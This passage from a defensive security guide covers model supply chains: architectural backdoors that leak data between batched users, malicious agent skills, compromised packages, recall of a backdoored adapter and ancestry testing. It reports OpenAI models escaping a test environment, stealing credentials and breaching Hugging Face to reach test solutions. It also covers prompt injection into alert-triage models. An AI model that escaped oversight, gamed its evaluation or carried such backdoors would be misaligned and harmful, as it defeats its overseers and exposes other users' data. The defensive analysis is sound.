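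Someone could also deliberately build such a leak into a model. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) altered a model's sequence of operations and left its weights almost unchanged. The altered model works normally until a request contains a trigger. It then copies data between rows of the batch, so the attacker can read or replace another user's answer. Both attacks always work once the trigger is present, because the model just copies memory.

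A third version steers the other user's answer, for example by making the model repeat the user's question so the attacker can collect it. It is less reliable. On three models with two to eight billion parameters, the best settings made the model repeat the question in 88% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. The attacker cannot choose whose request is in the same batch, so the method is better suited to collecting data from arbitrary users than to spying on one person.

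Küchler and colleagues also built a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, which examines a model's operations before anyone deploys it:

1. It gives each user's input in a batch a different label.
2. It follows the labels through every operation. If an operation combines data from two users, the result carries both labels.
3. It checks the final outputs. If each user's output carries only that user's label, the checker has proved that the model keeps users apart for that input size.

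The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269, none of which appeared to be malicious. All 269 used an operation that compresses numbers while the model runs, based on the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's input can slightly change another's result. An attacker would probably find this hard to use. The other 1,050 files received neither verdict because the checker needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation in the model. Checking even the largest files took under 30 minutes.

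The checker reads only ONNX, a format that stores a model's operations along with its weights, and each proof covers one set of input sizes. An attacker could make a backdoor respond only to other sizes, so the firm would have to check every variant it deploys. The checker also does not account for timing leaks.

The contracts adapter cannot carry this kind of backdoor, because it only supplies numbers for operations that the engine already performs. An ONNX file, a model with its own loading code or a tampered engine could carry one. The firm's rules against bundled code also protect the other teams, as long as the engine uses its own code for the model's architecture. If the firm serves ONNX models to several teams at once, the checker is a good addition to the file checks. Without the checker, the firm can run the untrusted model with a batch size of one, which removes the leak but leaves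 much of the processor idle.

In some mixture-of-experts models, one user's input can unintentionally influence another user's answer. Küchler and colleagues cite work showing that this can happen when each expert picks its tokens from the whole batch. gpt-oss-120b avoids this because it picks experts for each token separately.

### Malicious skills in the ClawHub marketplace

An adapter affects only what the model writes, but a plug-in can open files, send messages and log in to other systems using real credentials. Unit 42 found that a skill installed in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, gets the agent's full authority, including its open sessions with other services.

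OpenClaw's official marketplace, ClawHub, opened in January 2026. In early February, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, as Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports. By February 16 it had found 824 among more than 10,700. Snyk's *ToxicSkills*, from another security company, covers 3,984 skills. Unit 42 cites a further estimate from Bitdefender. The published shares range from about 2% to 17%:

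| Count | Skills examined | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February, malicious | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16, malicious | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Bitdefender, first weeks, malicious | Not given by Unit 42 | Not given by Unit 42 | About 17% |
| Snyk, malicious after human review | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Snyk, at least one critical issue | 3,984 | 534 | 13.4% |

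Part of the difference comes from what each company counted. Snyk's critical issues may include careless designs that an attacker could exploit, so its 13.4% is not the share of skills that are hostile.

Mass uploading explains more of the difference. Of the first 341 malicious skills Koi found, 335 seemed to come from one campaign that published nearly identical skills under many names. Without that campaign, Koi's count is 6 malicious skills among the other 2,522, or about one in 420. That is much closer to the one in 630 from the study of 98,380 public skills. The percentage of malicious skills at any moment therefore depends heavily on whether a campaign is under way and how quickly the marketplace removes the campaign's uploads.

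Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) gives another figure for the same campaign, 1,184 skills, and dates it to late January. Koi's complete audit a few days later found only 335, so Tencent's number probably includes later uploads or skills ClawHub had already removed. The marketplace grew from under 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April, so counts quickly go out of date.

ClawHub now publishes verdicts on skills. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a dataset from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, combines these verdicts with evidence from three kinds of scanner for 67,453 skills. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues do not use the dataset to estimate how many skills are malicious, which seems wise. A firm can use the verdicts to reject skills early, but a clean verdict shouldn't replace its own review.

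These percentages don't measure the risk an employee faces, because attackers imitated things people search for. Koi found 29 skills with misspelled versions of ClawHub's own name, 28 that posed as automatic updaters and 17 that claimed to connect to Google's office tools. In the main campaign, attackers used the skill's documentation to tell users to install another program first. That program was the malware, so someone who reviewed only the skill's code could have missed it.

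### Limiting what a plug-in can do

The controls below assume that the contracts plug-in may turn hostile after the review.

The plug-in should run in the small virtual machine it already has, outside both the engine and the program that manages the conversation. Koi found a weather skill that read the agent's credentials file and sent the contents to an outside address. A separate machine without that file or general internet access would have stopped it.

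Some vLLM plug-ins have to run inside the server. An endpoint plug-in can add web addresses to the engine or take over an existing one, such as the address where teams send their questions. vLLM loads endpoint plug-ins only if the operator names them. It loads other kinds by default once they are installed, unless the operator lists the allowed plug-ins in the VLLM_PLUGINS setting. The firm should set that list on every shared engine and leave third-party plug-ins out of it.

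**Narrow credentials that expire.** The plug-in's read-only credential for the contracts folder should ideally carry the rights of the person who asked the question, so that a junior employee can't use the plug-in to read files that only the directors may open. If the credential expires after an hour, an attacker who steals a copy can use it for an hour at most. Expiry does little against a hostile plug-in that is still running, since it will keep receiving new credentials, but it makes a credential found in a leaked log file or an old backup much less useful to an attacker.

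**An approved list with pinned versions.** The gateway should refuse any plug-in that isn't on the list. The list should identify each plug-in by publisher, version and hash, so that a misspelled name matches nothing. Automatic updates should be off. The firm cannot pin the code of a plug-in that runs on its publisher's servers, but it can save each tool's description, which the model uses to decide when and how to call the tool, and stop the plug-in if the description changes.

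**Review of updates.** A reviewer can compare a new version with the approved one instead of reading it all again. New network addresses, new permissions and new instructions to install something deserve the most attention, but the reviewer still has to read changes to ordinary code. In two of the skills Koi found, the harmful line was about 180 lines into an otherwise working market search and ran only when someone searched.

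Approval should also cover combinations of adapters and plug-ins. A plug-in that reads contracts and one that sends email may each be harmless alone, but together they give a backdoored adapter a way to copy documents out of the firm. If another team wants an email plug-in on the same engine, the gateway has to block that plug-in for requests that specify the contracts adapter.

### When to share the server and what a separate copy costs

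Sharing saves a great deal of memory. Suppose each adapter takes 100 MB and each processor has 80 GB of memory.

| Arrangement | Weights in memory | Minimum processors |
|---|---|---|
| One engine with the base model and 30 adapters | 68 GB | 1 |
| A second engine for adapters from outside publishers | 133 GB | 2 |
| A separate copy of the base model for each team | About 1,950 GB | 30 |

Each copy of the base model also needs memory for requests in progress. An 80 GB processor has about 15 GB left after loading the 65 GB of weights, and if only one team uses the copy, most of that memory sits idle outside busy hours.

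If each of the firm's eight processors runs a copy of the shared engine, reserving one for the contracts team cuts everyone else's capacity by an eighth. At the Amazon prices Bitchebe and Balmau give for a machine with eight A100 processors, one processor costs $4.10 to $5.12 an hour, or roughly $3,000 to $3,700 a month.

For that money, a separate copy would protect the other 29 teams from a flaw in the adapter-loading code, a naming mistake or a faulty cache. It would also protect the contracts team's documents from a batch leak like the one in vLLM. It would not protect the lawyers who use the contracts adapter from a backdoor in that adapter, because the backdoor would work just as well on a private engine.

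For this firm, sharing is reasonable once the adapter has reached production, under these conditions:

- The engine runs vLLM 0.27.0 or later, which includes the fixes for the batch leak and the API key bypass.
- The engine loads the adapter at startup, under a name that contains its hash, and runtime loading stays off.
- The gateway controls which teams may use the adapter and adds a salt for each team.
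- No cache is shared between engines unless its key includes the adapter and the salt.

The adapter needs its own copy while it is still unverified, which the evaluation zone already provides. It also needs one if the contracts team wants a merged version, or if even a leak to a colleague would be serious, for example when the lawyers are preparing a takeover the rest of the firm doesn't know about. A hosting company whose customers compete with each other should give any customer with confidential data a separate engine, and charge for it.

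The second engine in the table becomes attractive when several teams want adapters from outside publishers. It uses 65 GB whether it serves one adapter or ten, and it keeps them out of the process that handles everyone else's work. The adapters on it could still affect each other through the flaws above, so the firm should apply the same conditions there.

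## Shared dependencies that connect separated systems

The firm now has three accounts, separate stores, isolated test machines and a set of conditions for its shared engine. But its engineers still log in to all three accounts through one service, and the machines in those accounts probably install software from one shared source and send their logs to one shared system. People tend to see these services as routine office infrastructure and leave them off the diagrams they use to check separation. The nightly script that makes 28 forbidden attempts on the model stores would not detect them either, because it tests only who can read and write model files.

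### The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a pipeline that processes datasets from its users. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that a malicious dataset had exploited two flaws in that pipeline earlier that month and run code on a production worker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the intruders were OpenAI models that had left a test environment.

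The worker was one machine among many, and the damage came from what the intruders could reach from it:

1. They took control of the machine on which the worker ran, and from there collected cloud and cluster credentials.
2. They read a store that held 136 keys in a single object.
3. One of the 136 was a reusable key for adding machines to the company's private network. The intruders used it to add 181 machines of their own.
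4. With that network access and shared administrator credentials, they moved into several internal clusters and reached the source code repository.

The details in steps 2 to 4 come from two security vendors. Tailscale, which makes the private-network software, reported that the intruders neither found nor exploited a flaw in its product; the key worked as designed. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the intruders had administrator rights within 13 hours and that the 181 registrations triggered no alerts. In 2024, Wiz had also found credentials within reach of a Hugging Face machine that ran strangers' files.

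The intrusion lasted from July 9 to 13. The public accounts describe its effects as follows:

| Outcome | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Reached | Several internal clusters, service credentials, source code, five customer datasets, and records of search queries on the dataset server |
| No sign of tampering | Public models, datasets and Spaces; container images and published packages |
| Rebuilt or replaced | The compromised machines, about a third of the infrastructure in all, and the affected credentials, with a wider replacement of other secrets as a precaution |

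Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the names of the five datasets suggest they held challenges and solutions for the test the models were taking.

The middle row matters most to firms that download from the hub, but it establishes less than it appears to. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorised packages does not prove that the intruders lacked the access to publish one. A firm that pins revisions and compares hashes with its own records does not need to answer that question for the models it already holds.

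Hugging Face rebuilt many machines from clean images instead of cleaning them one by one. SANS, a security training organisation, attributes this to test code the intruders left behind, which investigators could not tell apart from real rootkits (programs that hide an attacker's presence). The SANS writer helped write a review of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and says readers should discount the account accordingly, but the reasoning does not depend on that affiliation. If nobody can say what an intruder did to a machine, replacing it usually takes less work than finding out.

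Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, detected the compromise late, through a combination of several signals. Kaspersky notes that the company's defences had blocked many earlier attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Most of the advice that followed concerns the first machine. Rapid7, another security vendor, recommends that firms separate workers that process outside data from surrounding systems and give them no broad cloud or cluster credentials. In the example firm, these workers include the file scanners in intake. They open strangers' files all day, and an attacker could use one of those files to exploit a bug in a scanner and take control of the machine.

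### Finding what the zones have in common

The platform team can look for links like the reusable network key by making one list for each zone and comparing the lists.

1. **List what each zone uses.** The list should include every service that the machines contact, every credential they hold, the software they install, and the people and automated jobs that can change any of it. A month of network logs will usually turn up a few connections nobody remembered. To compare credentials without copying them around, staff can compare their hashes.
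2. **Follow each item back.** The engine's software image comes from a build system, which installs packages from a package proxy, a server that fetches public software and keeps copies. The proxy belongs on the list even though no engine ever contacts it.
3. **Mark everything that appears on more than one list.**
4. **Ask what a compromise would reach.** For each marked item, the team writes down what an attacker who controlled it could read, change or log in to in every zone.
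5. **Ask who could attack it.** An item is most dangerous when an unverified component can get at it and production relies on it.

Two machines with similar images have hundreds of packages in common, so the team can start with those that handle credentials, accept network connections or update themselves.

Suppose the team finds eight shared items:

| Shared item | Zones that depend on it | Can an unverified component get at it? | What an attacker who controlled it could reach |
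|---|---|---|---|
| Logging service | All three | Yes, it receives output from test machines | Prompts and any passwords that programs have logged |
| Package proxy | All three | Yes, through a scanner in intake | Every machine that installs a package from it |
| Build system | Evaluation, production | Only through a bad package | Every engine image, and so all 30 teams' requests |
| Network key | All three | Yes, after an escape to the host | A place on the private network |
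| Secrets store | All three | Yes, after an escape to the host | Every credential that the host's account may read |
| Login service | All three | No | Everything that engineers and approvers can do |
| Gateway | Evaluation, production | Yes, test answers pass through it | All teams' prompts, and the right to load adapters |
| vLLM | Evaluation, production | Yes, it loads the components | Nothing at once, but one flaw works in both zones |

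The package proxy is probably the most dangerous of these shared dependencies, though it looks harmless. It may accept uploads from any machine inside the firm because a developer once needed to share an internal package. A hostile model file that takes over an intake scanner could then upload an altered package under a familiar name. The build system would install that package in the next engine image, which would go to production. The model file would never leave intake, so the promotion record would show nothing unusual.

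Two changes break this path. The scanners' account should have read-only access to the proxy, and the production build should accept only packages whose hashes are on an approved list. Neither takes much work, but the team would have had no reason to make them if it had looked only at where the model files go.

The logging service lets a test machine send data out of a zone that should be sealed, to anyone who can read the logs. If the firm uses a language model to sort its alerts, as Hugging Face does, a hostile component can also put instructions for that model in its output. The firm should store evaluation logs separately and treat their text as untrusted.

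### The compromised LiteLLM releases

The package proxy example has a close real counterpart. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway and Python library for calling language models. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python software comes. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the incident to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code before each release. They name three causes:

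- All steps of the build ran in one shared environment, so a program in one step could read secrets meant for another.
- The credentials for publishing releases were long-lived and sat in that environment.
- The build did not fix the scanner's version, so it picked up a compromised one.

When LiteLLM added a security scanner to its build, it unintentionally gave the scanner's publisher a way to obtain LiteLLM's release credentials. The scanner didn't need them to do its job. A dependency list that leaves out security tools would not show this access.

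According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the altered versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what they found to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the release could spread to Kubernetes clusters. Such a program is dangerous on a gateway because the gateway usually holds the keys to every model service behind it.

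Users who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image pins the version of everything it installs. Others may have received the bad release without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and tool servers include it as a dependency. A firm may therefore find it on its lists only by tracing items back, as in step 2.

The two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, but LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check. The scanning scripts published with the notice cover only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44, and they use the current date unless someone changes it, so a firm that runs them unaltered could get a false all-clear. Searching for the two version numbers across all dates is safer, because a firm's own package proxy may have saved a copy and kept supplying it after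 PyPI removed the original.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases, and rebuilt its process so that tests, security scans and publishing run in separate environments. It also planned to use short-lived credentials and to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages. The waiting period is the easiest of these measures for the firm to copy. A one-day delay would have kept both bad versions out. It would also delay security fixes by a day, so the firm needs a faster route for urgent patches, with a person reviewing each one.

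This account comes from the compromised company. In both statements, it describes the cause as its current understanding, with outside investigators still at work. The three build weaknesses, however, are facts about LiteLLM's own systems and would have needed fixing whatever the investigators found.

Attackers may not need to compromise a scanner to get publishing rights. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sells tools that find leaked secrets, but the count includes only credentials that still worked. Some of them let the holder push code into widely installed software. The firm should run a similar search on its own training data before sharing an adapter's training set externally.

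### One flaw in several serving engines

Two zones that share no server or credential can still share a flaw through code that somebody copied years ago. A serving engine often consists of several programs, sometimes on several machines, that send each other messages. In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running its models, read these messages as pickle data without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could connect to the message port could therefore run code on the server.

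Oligo Security then found nearly the same code in other engines. Its *ShadowMQ* write-up describes how developers had copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's server borrowed from both.

| Project | Fixed | How |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with a data-only format |
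| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Accepts only messages signed with a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with a data-only format |
| SGLang | Incomplete | Partial fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No fix | Research software |

The last two rows describe the projects as they were when Oligo published its findings. They may have changed since. *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (The Hacker News, 2025) dates the publication to November 2025. The firm's vLLM is much newer than the fix, but the firm should still ensure that only the engine's own machines can connect to its message ports. Oligo found thousands of ports of this type open to the internet, some clearly on production model servers.

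Severity ratings would have been an unreliable guide. The original flaw in Meta's code has two published scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, so a firm that patches only flaws scoring above 7 would have patched or ignored it depending on which score it used.

These findings weaken the case for running one engine in evaluation and a different one in production so that no single flaw affects both. With vLLM in one zone and SGLang in the other, the firm would have had the same flaw in both, under two names, and two sets of updates to follow. The evaluation results would also be less useful, because testers would be observing the adapter in software that the 30 teams do not use.

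### One hardened copy or several

For each shared item, the firm can keep one well-protected copy or give each zone its own. Hugging Face argued for a single copy in an article about its secrets service, published before the intrusion. The company said centralisation had removed inconsistencies between its cloud providers, clusters and build systems, and had made audits automatic. Public accounts of the breach don't list that service as a cause. But if one account can read 136 keys from a store, an attacker who takes over that account can read them all.

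Separate copies limit that loss but need more upkeep. If an item needs a two-hour update every month, one copy takes 24 hours a year and three take 72. Automation reduces the difference, but someone has to notice when it stops working on a rarely used copy. The engines that Oligo examined are an extreme case of neglected copies. Meta fixed its code in October 2024, and the next project to fix its copy did so seven months later.

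A rough calculation helps decide between them. Suppose outsiders have a 2% chance each year of breaking into any one copy of a service, and a hostile component has a 10% chance of breaking into a copy it can reach. These numbers are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on them.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that an attacker controls production's copy |
|---|---|
| One copy that unverified components can reach | 1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8% |
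| Production has its own copy | 2% |
| Production has its own copy, and neglect doubles the outside risk | 4% |
| One copy that unverified components cannot reach | 2% |

Splitting a service into separate copies is worth the trouble when unverified components can reach it, even if staff maintain the extra copy poorly. When those components can't reach it, splitting barely benefits production, and a neglected copy could make matters worse. The calculation assumes the copies are independent, but they aren't if both run the same flawed software, so both still need to be patched promptly.

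On this basis, the firm could deal with its eight items as follows:

| Shared item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Logging service | Separate storage for evaluation logs |
| Package proxy | A separate proxy for production builds, which holds only approved packages |
| Build system | One system, with separate machines and credentials for scanning, building and publishing |
| Network key | A new key for each machine, which works once |
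| Secrets store | One service, with a separate account for each machine that can read only its own entries |
| Login service | One service, with hardware security keys and a second approver for production changes |
| Gateway | A separate gateway for evaluation |
| vLLM | The same version in both zones, patched together |

An attacker who controls the login service controls everything. The firm still uses a single service because three would mean three sets of accounts to close when an engineer leaves, and a forgotten account is a more likely way in than a flaw in a well-maintained service. Production changes need a second approver so that one stolen login is not enough to make them.

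Tailscale describes two ways to avoid keeping long-lived keys where a workload can read them. A vault can issue temporary credentials without revealing the permanent ones behind them, but Tailscale says this takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. Alternatively, a proxy can add the credential to the workload's requests, so the workload never holds it. Tailscale sells such a proxy and says it would have prevented the intruders from reading the 136 keys. That seems right, but the proxy then holds all the credentials and becomes a shared dependency itself. If the firm adopts this approach, each zone should have its own proxy.

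### What the firm needs in order to recover

Some dependencies matter only during recovery from an attack. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the recovery to replacing credentials in bulk and to immutable infrastructure, meaning servers that staff replace from a fixed image and never alter in place. Both depend on parts that the intruders had not damaged. Hugging Face could rebuild from its container images because it had verified that they were clean. If an attacker had controlled the system that built those images, every rebuilt machine would have been suspect.

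The firm should therefore keep the hashes of its approved images, and a copy of the images, in an account that neither the build system nor the everyday login service can write to. It also needs a way in that does not depend on the login service, such as two emergency accounts whose hardware keys are kept in a safe. Replacing 136 credentials in a hurry is much easier with a list of what uses each one, and the team already has most of that list from comparing its zones.

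Hugging Face's responders initially relied on commercial language models to analyse the attackers' logs, a dependency few firms would have thought to record. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now advises organisations to test in advance whether a model they can run themselves will analyse malicious code.

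The firm already has an open-weight model, but it runs on the shared engine, behind the gateway and the login service, and these systems may be under investigation during an incident. The platform team should keep a second copy of the weights, with its own engine and no connection to the other zones, and test whether it answers when given the commands from a past attack.

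## Tracing and withdrawing a component found to be unsafe

Suppose the contracts adapter has been in production for four months when a security researcher shows that its publisher trained a backdoor into it. If a contract names a particular supplier, the adapter leaves the liability clause out of its summary. The firm's tests missed this because none of the invented contracts named that supplier. The platform team now has to remove the adapter from every place it has reached, including any model built from it.

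The team should first work out what kind of fault the component has, because that determines where the damage can be. Hostile code in a file may have compromised every machine that loaded the file, along with the credentials on those machines. This includes machines that used the file to train a new model, even if the new model's own files are clean. A learned backdoor doesn't harm the machine, but other models can inherit it, and anything the model wrote in response to the backdoor's trigger may be wrong.

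### Seven steps and the records they need

| Step | Record it needs | What happens without the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block the component's hashes | The hash of every file, from the promotion record | The team can block only names, and a renamed copy still loads |
| 2. Stop new loads | Each engine's startup settings, and a list of who can load components | An engine that restarts overnight may load the component again |
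| 3. Find running copies | A log of every load, with the machine, time and hash | Staff have to search or restart every machine |
| 4. Preserve evidence | Logs that cover the whole period, and copies of the affected machines' memory and disks | Nobody can tell what an attacker did, so the team has to assume the worst |
| 5. Find derived models | The hashes of each model's parents | The team has to test the ancestry of every model it cannot account for |
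| 6. Replace credentials | A list of what each machine and tool can reach | The team has to replace every credential in the zone |
| 7. Restore a known version | An earlier approved version, and a copy that the incident could not reach | Users wait while the firm finds and checks a replacement |

The firm's engines load only files whose hashes are in the promotion record, so removing the adapter's entries completes step 1. The removal does not affect engines that are already running, because they checked the hashes when they started. The gateway can immediately refuse requests that name the adapter. This is enough for now if the problem is a backdoor in an unmerged adapter, because the adapter affects only those requests.

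If the component has run hostile code on a machine, the team should cut the machine's network connections but leave it switched on until someone has copied its memory, which may hold the only trace of a program that never wrote to disk. The team can cancel the machine's credentials immediately, but should issue new ones only to rebuilt machines, because hostile code that is still running could read those too.

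Nobody should delete the component, because finding models derived from it may require its weights, and the publisher may take down the public copy. The team can instead move the files to a locked folder in intake that no engine can read.

### How far flagged models spread

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured where unsafe models end up after people download them. They began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that were in a database of security reports run by the company Protect AI as of January 2026. The reports cover code that runs at loading, hidden changes to a model's structure, and unsafe operations that run when the model answers. The researchers then searched for these models in four places:

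| Place | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Models that others trained from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, with 22,963 downloads in total |
| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

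One sentiment-analysis model appears in all four. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 repositories mention it. Developers trained 24 other models from it and used it in 82 Spaces, and five repositories publish container images that include it. Only four of the 24 derived models use Safetensors; the rest kept the older format.

These figures measure possible exposure, not attacks. A program's code may mention a model without ever loading it, and the most frequently mentioned one is a Hugging Face test file. Some of the 16,977 are probably harmless too, since ModelScan, the open-source scanner connected with the database, sometimes raises false alarms.

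Nguyen and colleagues examined how programs load 289 of the flagged models. Of the 554 relevant places they found in the code, 553 met the conditions that the reported flaw needs. Most involved pickle files. In 272 places the code used a loading function that had no safeguard, and in 261 it left an available safeguard off. None of the recurring code patterns they found checked a hash or signature. The researchers also point out that common AI software doesn't warn developers when they load a flagged model, whereas ordinary software packages have audit tools for this.

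A firm that searches only its model store for an unsafe component would miss many places where it could remain. The search should also cover source code, container images, including old ones that a server could still start, and small applications deployed by individual teams.

### Why uploaders' tags miss derivatives

The 419 derivatives are a minimum, because Nguyen and colleagues found them through lineage tags. A lineage tag is an optional field in a model's description, called base_model on Hugging Face, where the uploader names the model they started from, and nobody verifies it.

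Most uploaders provide no lineage information. *TensorDex* (2026) reports that only 25.8% of the 2,751,212 model repositories on the hub in March 2026 had it. Even among the fifth with the most downloads, 54.3% had none. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a similar figure, with lineage information for 29.6% of about 1.9 million models.

These percentages overstate the problem because some untagged models are originals with no parent to name. If untagged models descended from flagged ones as often as tagged models do, there would be roughly 1,400 to 1,600 derivatives instead of 419. The real number is probably between 419 and that estimate.

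The tags that do exist can also mislead:

- **The name leads nowhere.** *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes tags that give a generic name or a folder on the uploader's own computer.
- **The tag came from another model.** Users often copy descriptions from other repositories or edit them in ways that break the true lineage, according to *TensorDex*.
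- **The model has several parents.** A merged model can list more than one, and a researcher who keeps only the most popular parent will lose an unsafe one.

Tagging errors compound over generations. If half of all derivatives have a correct tag, someone who follows the tags will find half of a model's children but only a quarter of its grandchildren.

The text of a model's page is a useful second source for identifying its parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports that a simple search of that text for model names found the right parent in 54.3% of test cases, and that the parent was nearly always the first name mentioned. But only about 67% of models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) had such a page.

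According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), enterprises rarely record how they alter models after downloading them. A firm can avoid this gap if its record of parent hashes also covers any adapters merged into a model.

### Testing ancestry by comparing answers

If the records are missing, the team can compare the models directly. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs no access to the weights. It relies on the fact that further training usually changes a model's answers only slightly, so a derived model tends to agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models. The test has four steps:

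1. Write short, unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Send them to the suspect model, the possible parent and a group of control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of the suspect. Record the first token that each model produces.
3. Calculate how often the suspect's token matches the parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
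4. Report a link only if the suspect matches the parent significantly more often than it matches every control. The threshold allows for the number of comparisons, since each one is another opportunity for a chance result.

The researchers tried this test on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to about four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts and no information about which candidate was the parent, the test was right in 90% to 95% of the cases where it named a parent. It found 80% to 90% of the true relationships.

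A recall is an easier case because the team already knows which parent it is looking for. With a named parent, the test's positive results were almost always right, although the experiment chose the wrong parents at random, so few would have been close relatives. The test still missed 10% to 20% of true derivatives. A match is therefore a good reason to withdraw a model, but a model without a match may still derive from the unsafe parent.

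The models that the method misses tend to be heavily retrained. It can also falsely match models that two developers trained independently on similar data. The tests did not include deliberately disguised models.

### A worked test and a misleading comparison group

Suppose the team finds an unlabelled model on a server and suspects that someone derived it from a withdrawn one. The team sends both models the same 1,000 prompts, and their first output tokens match on 45% of them. Unrelated models match the unlabelled model on 20%.

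If the suspect were also unrelated, the team would expect about 200 matches. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about 12.6 matches, the standard deviation, which is √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8). The actual result is 250 matches higher than expected, a gap of about 20 standard deviations, which chance would practically never produce.

This calculation treats the 20% as exact, but the team measured it with the same 1,000 prompts. The test by Nikolić and colleagues allows for chance in both numbers, which reduces the gap to about 12 standard deviations but doesn't change the conclusion.

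Neither calculation shows whether the team chose the right controls. The table uses the second method and keeps the suspect's match with the withdrawn model at 45%, but changes the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Its match with the suspect | Gap in standard deviations | What the team would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from unrelated families | 20% | 12 | The suspect is a derivative |
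| Independent models trained on similar data | 44% | Less than 1 | There is no evidence of a link |
| A group that includes another derivative of the withdrawn model | 50% | −2 | The suspect is closer to the controls than to the parent |

The first group leads to a false accusation if the suspect is an independent model from a family with similar training data, and the third group hides the link if the suspect is a derivative. Nikolić and colleagues found that pairs of separately trained models in their smaller-model collection matched on 33% of prompts on average. Two sizes of GPT-2 matched on 64%, so a 45% match between models related in that way would be very weak evidence that one was derived from the other.

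More prompts do not solve this problem. With 100,000 prompts, a gap between 44% and 45% becomes about 4.5 standard deviations, which looks convincing but may reflect only similar training data. The test did make more false matches as the researchers added prompts. Using too few controls also made it less reliable. With four controls chosen at random, only 55% of the parents the test named were correct in one collection, and under 10% in a more varied one.

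A publisher's name is also a poor guide to whether a control model is independent. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen family. NVIDIA built some Nemotron models from Qwen weights and others from its own. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue but 20.4% of the closest behavioural matches to the Nemotron models built from NVIDIA's own weights. NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the resemblance.

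The example firm has a simpler version of the same difficulty because all its models start from gpt-oss-120b. Compared with unrelated models, they would all look related to the contracts adapter. The right controls are the plain base model and the same base with other teams' adapters. Even with these controls, the differences in first tokens may be too small to measure reliably.

### Newer tests of model outputs

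The 2025 test names only a single parent, one of several weaknesses that researchers have since worked on. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for several ancestors at once. It checks whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect, adds the closest one to a list, and repeats until no remaining candidate stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. The paper also shows that methods that check candidates one by one raise more false alarms as the number of candidates grows.

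The 2025 test is also sensitive to prompt format. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested 770 pairs of models and queried each model in its usual format, so some received plain text and others a chat template. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the 2025 test found only 19.4% of related pairs, while Stemma's test found 87.8%.

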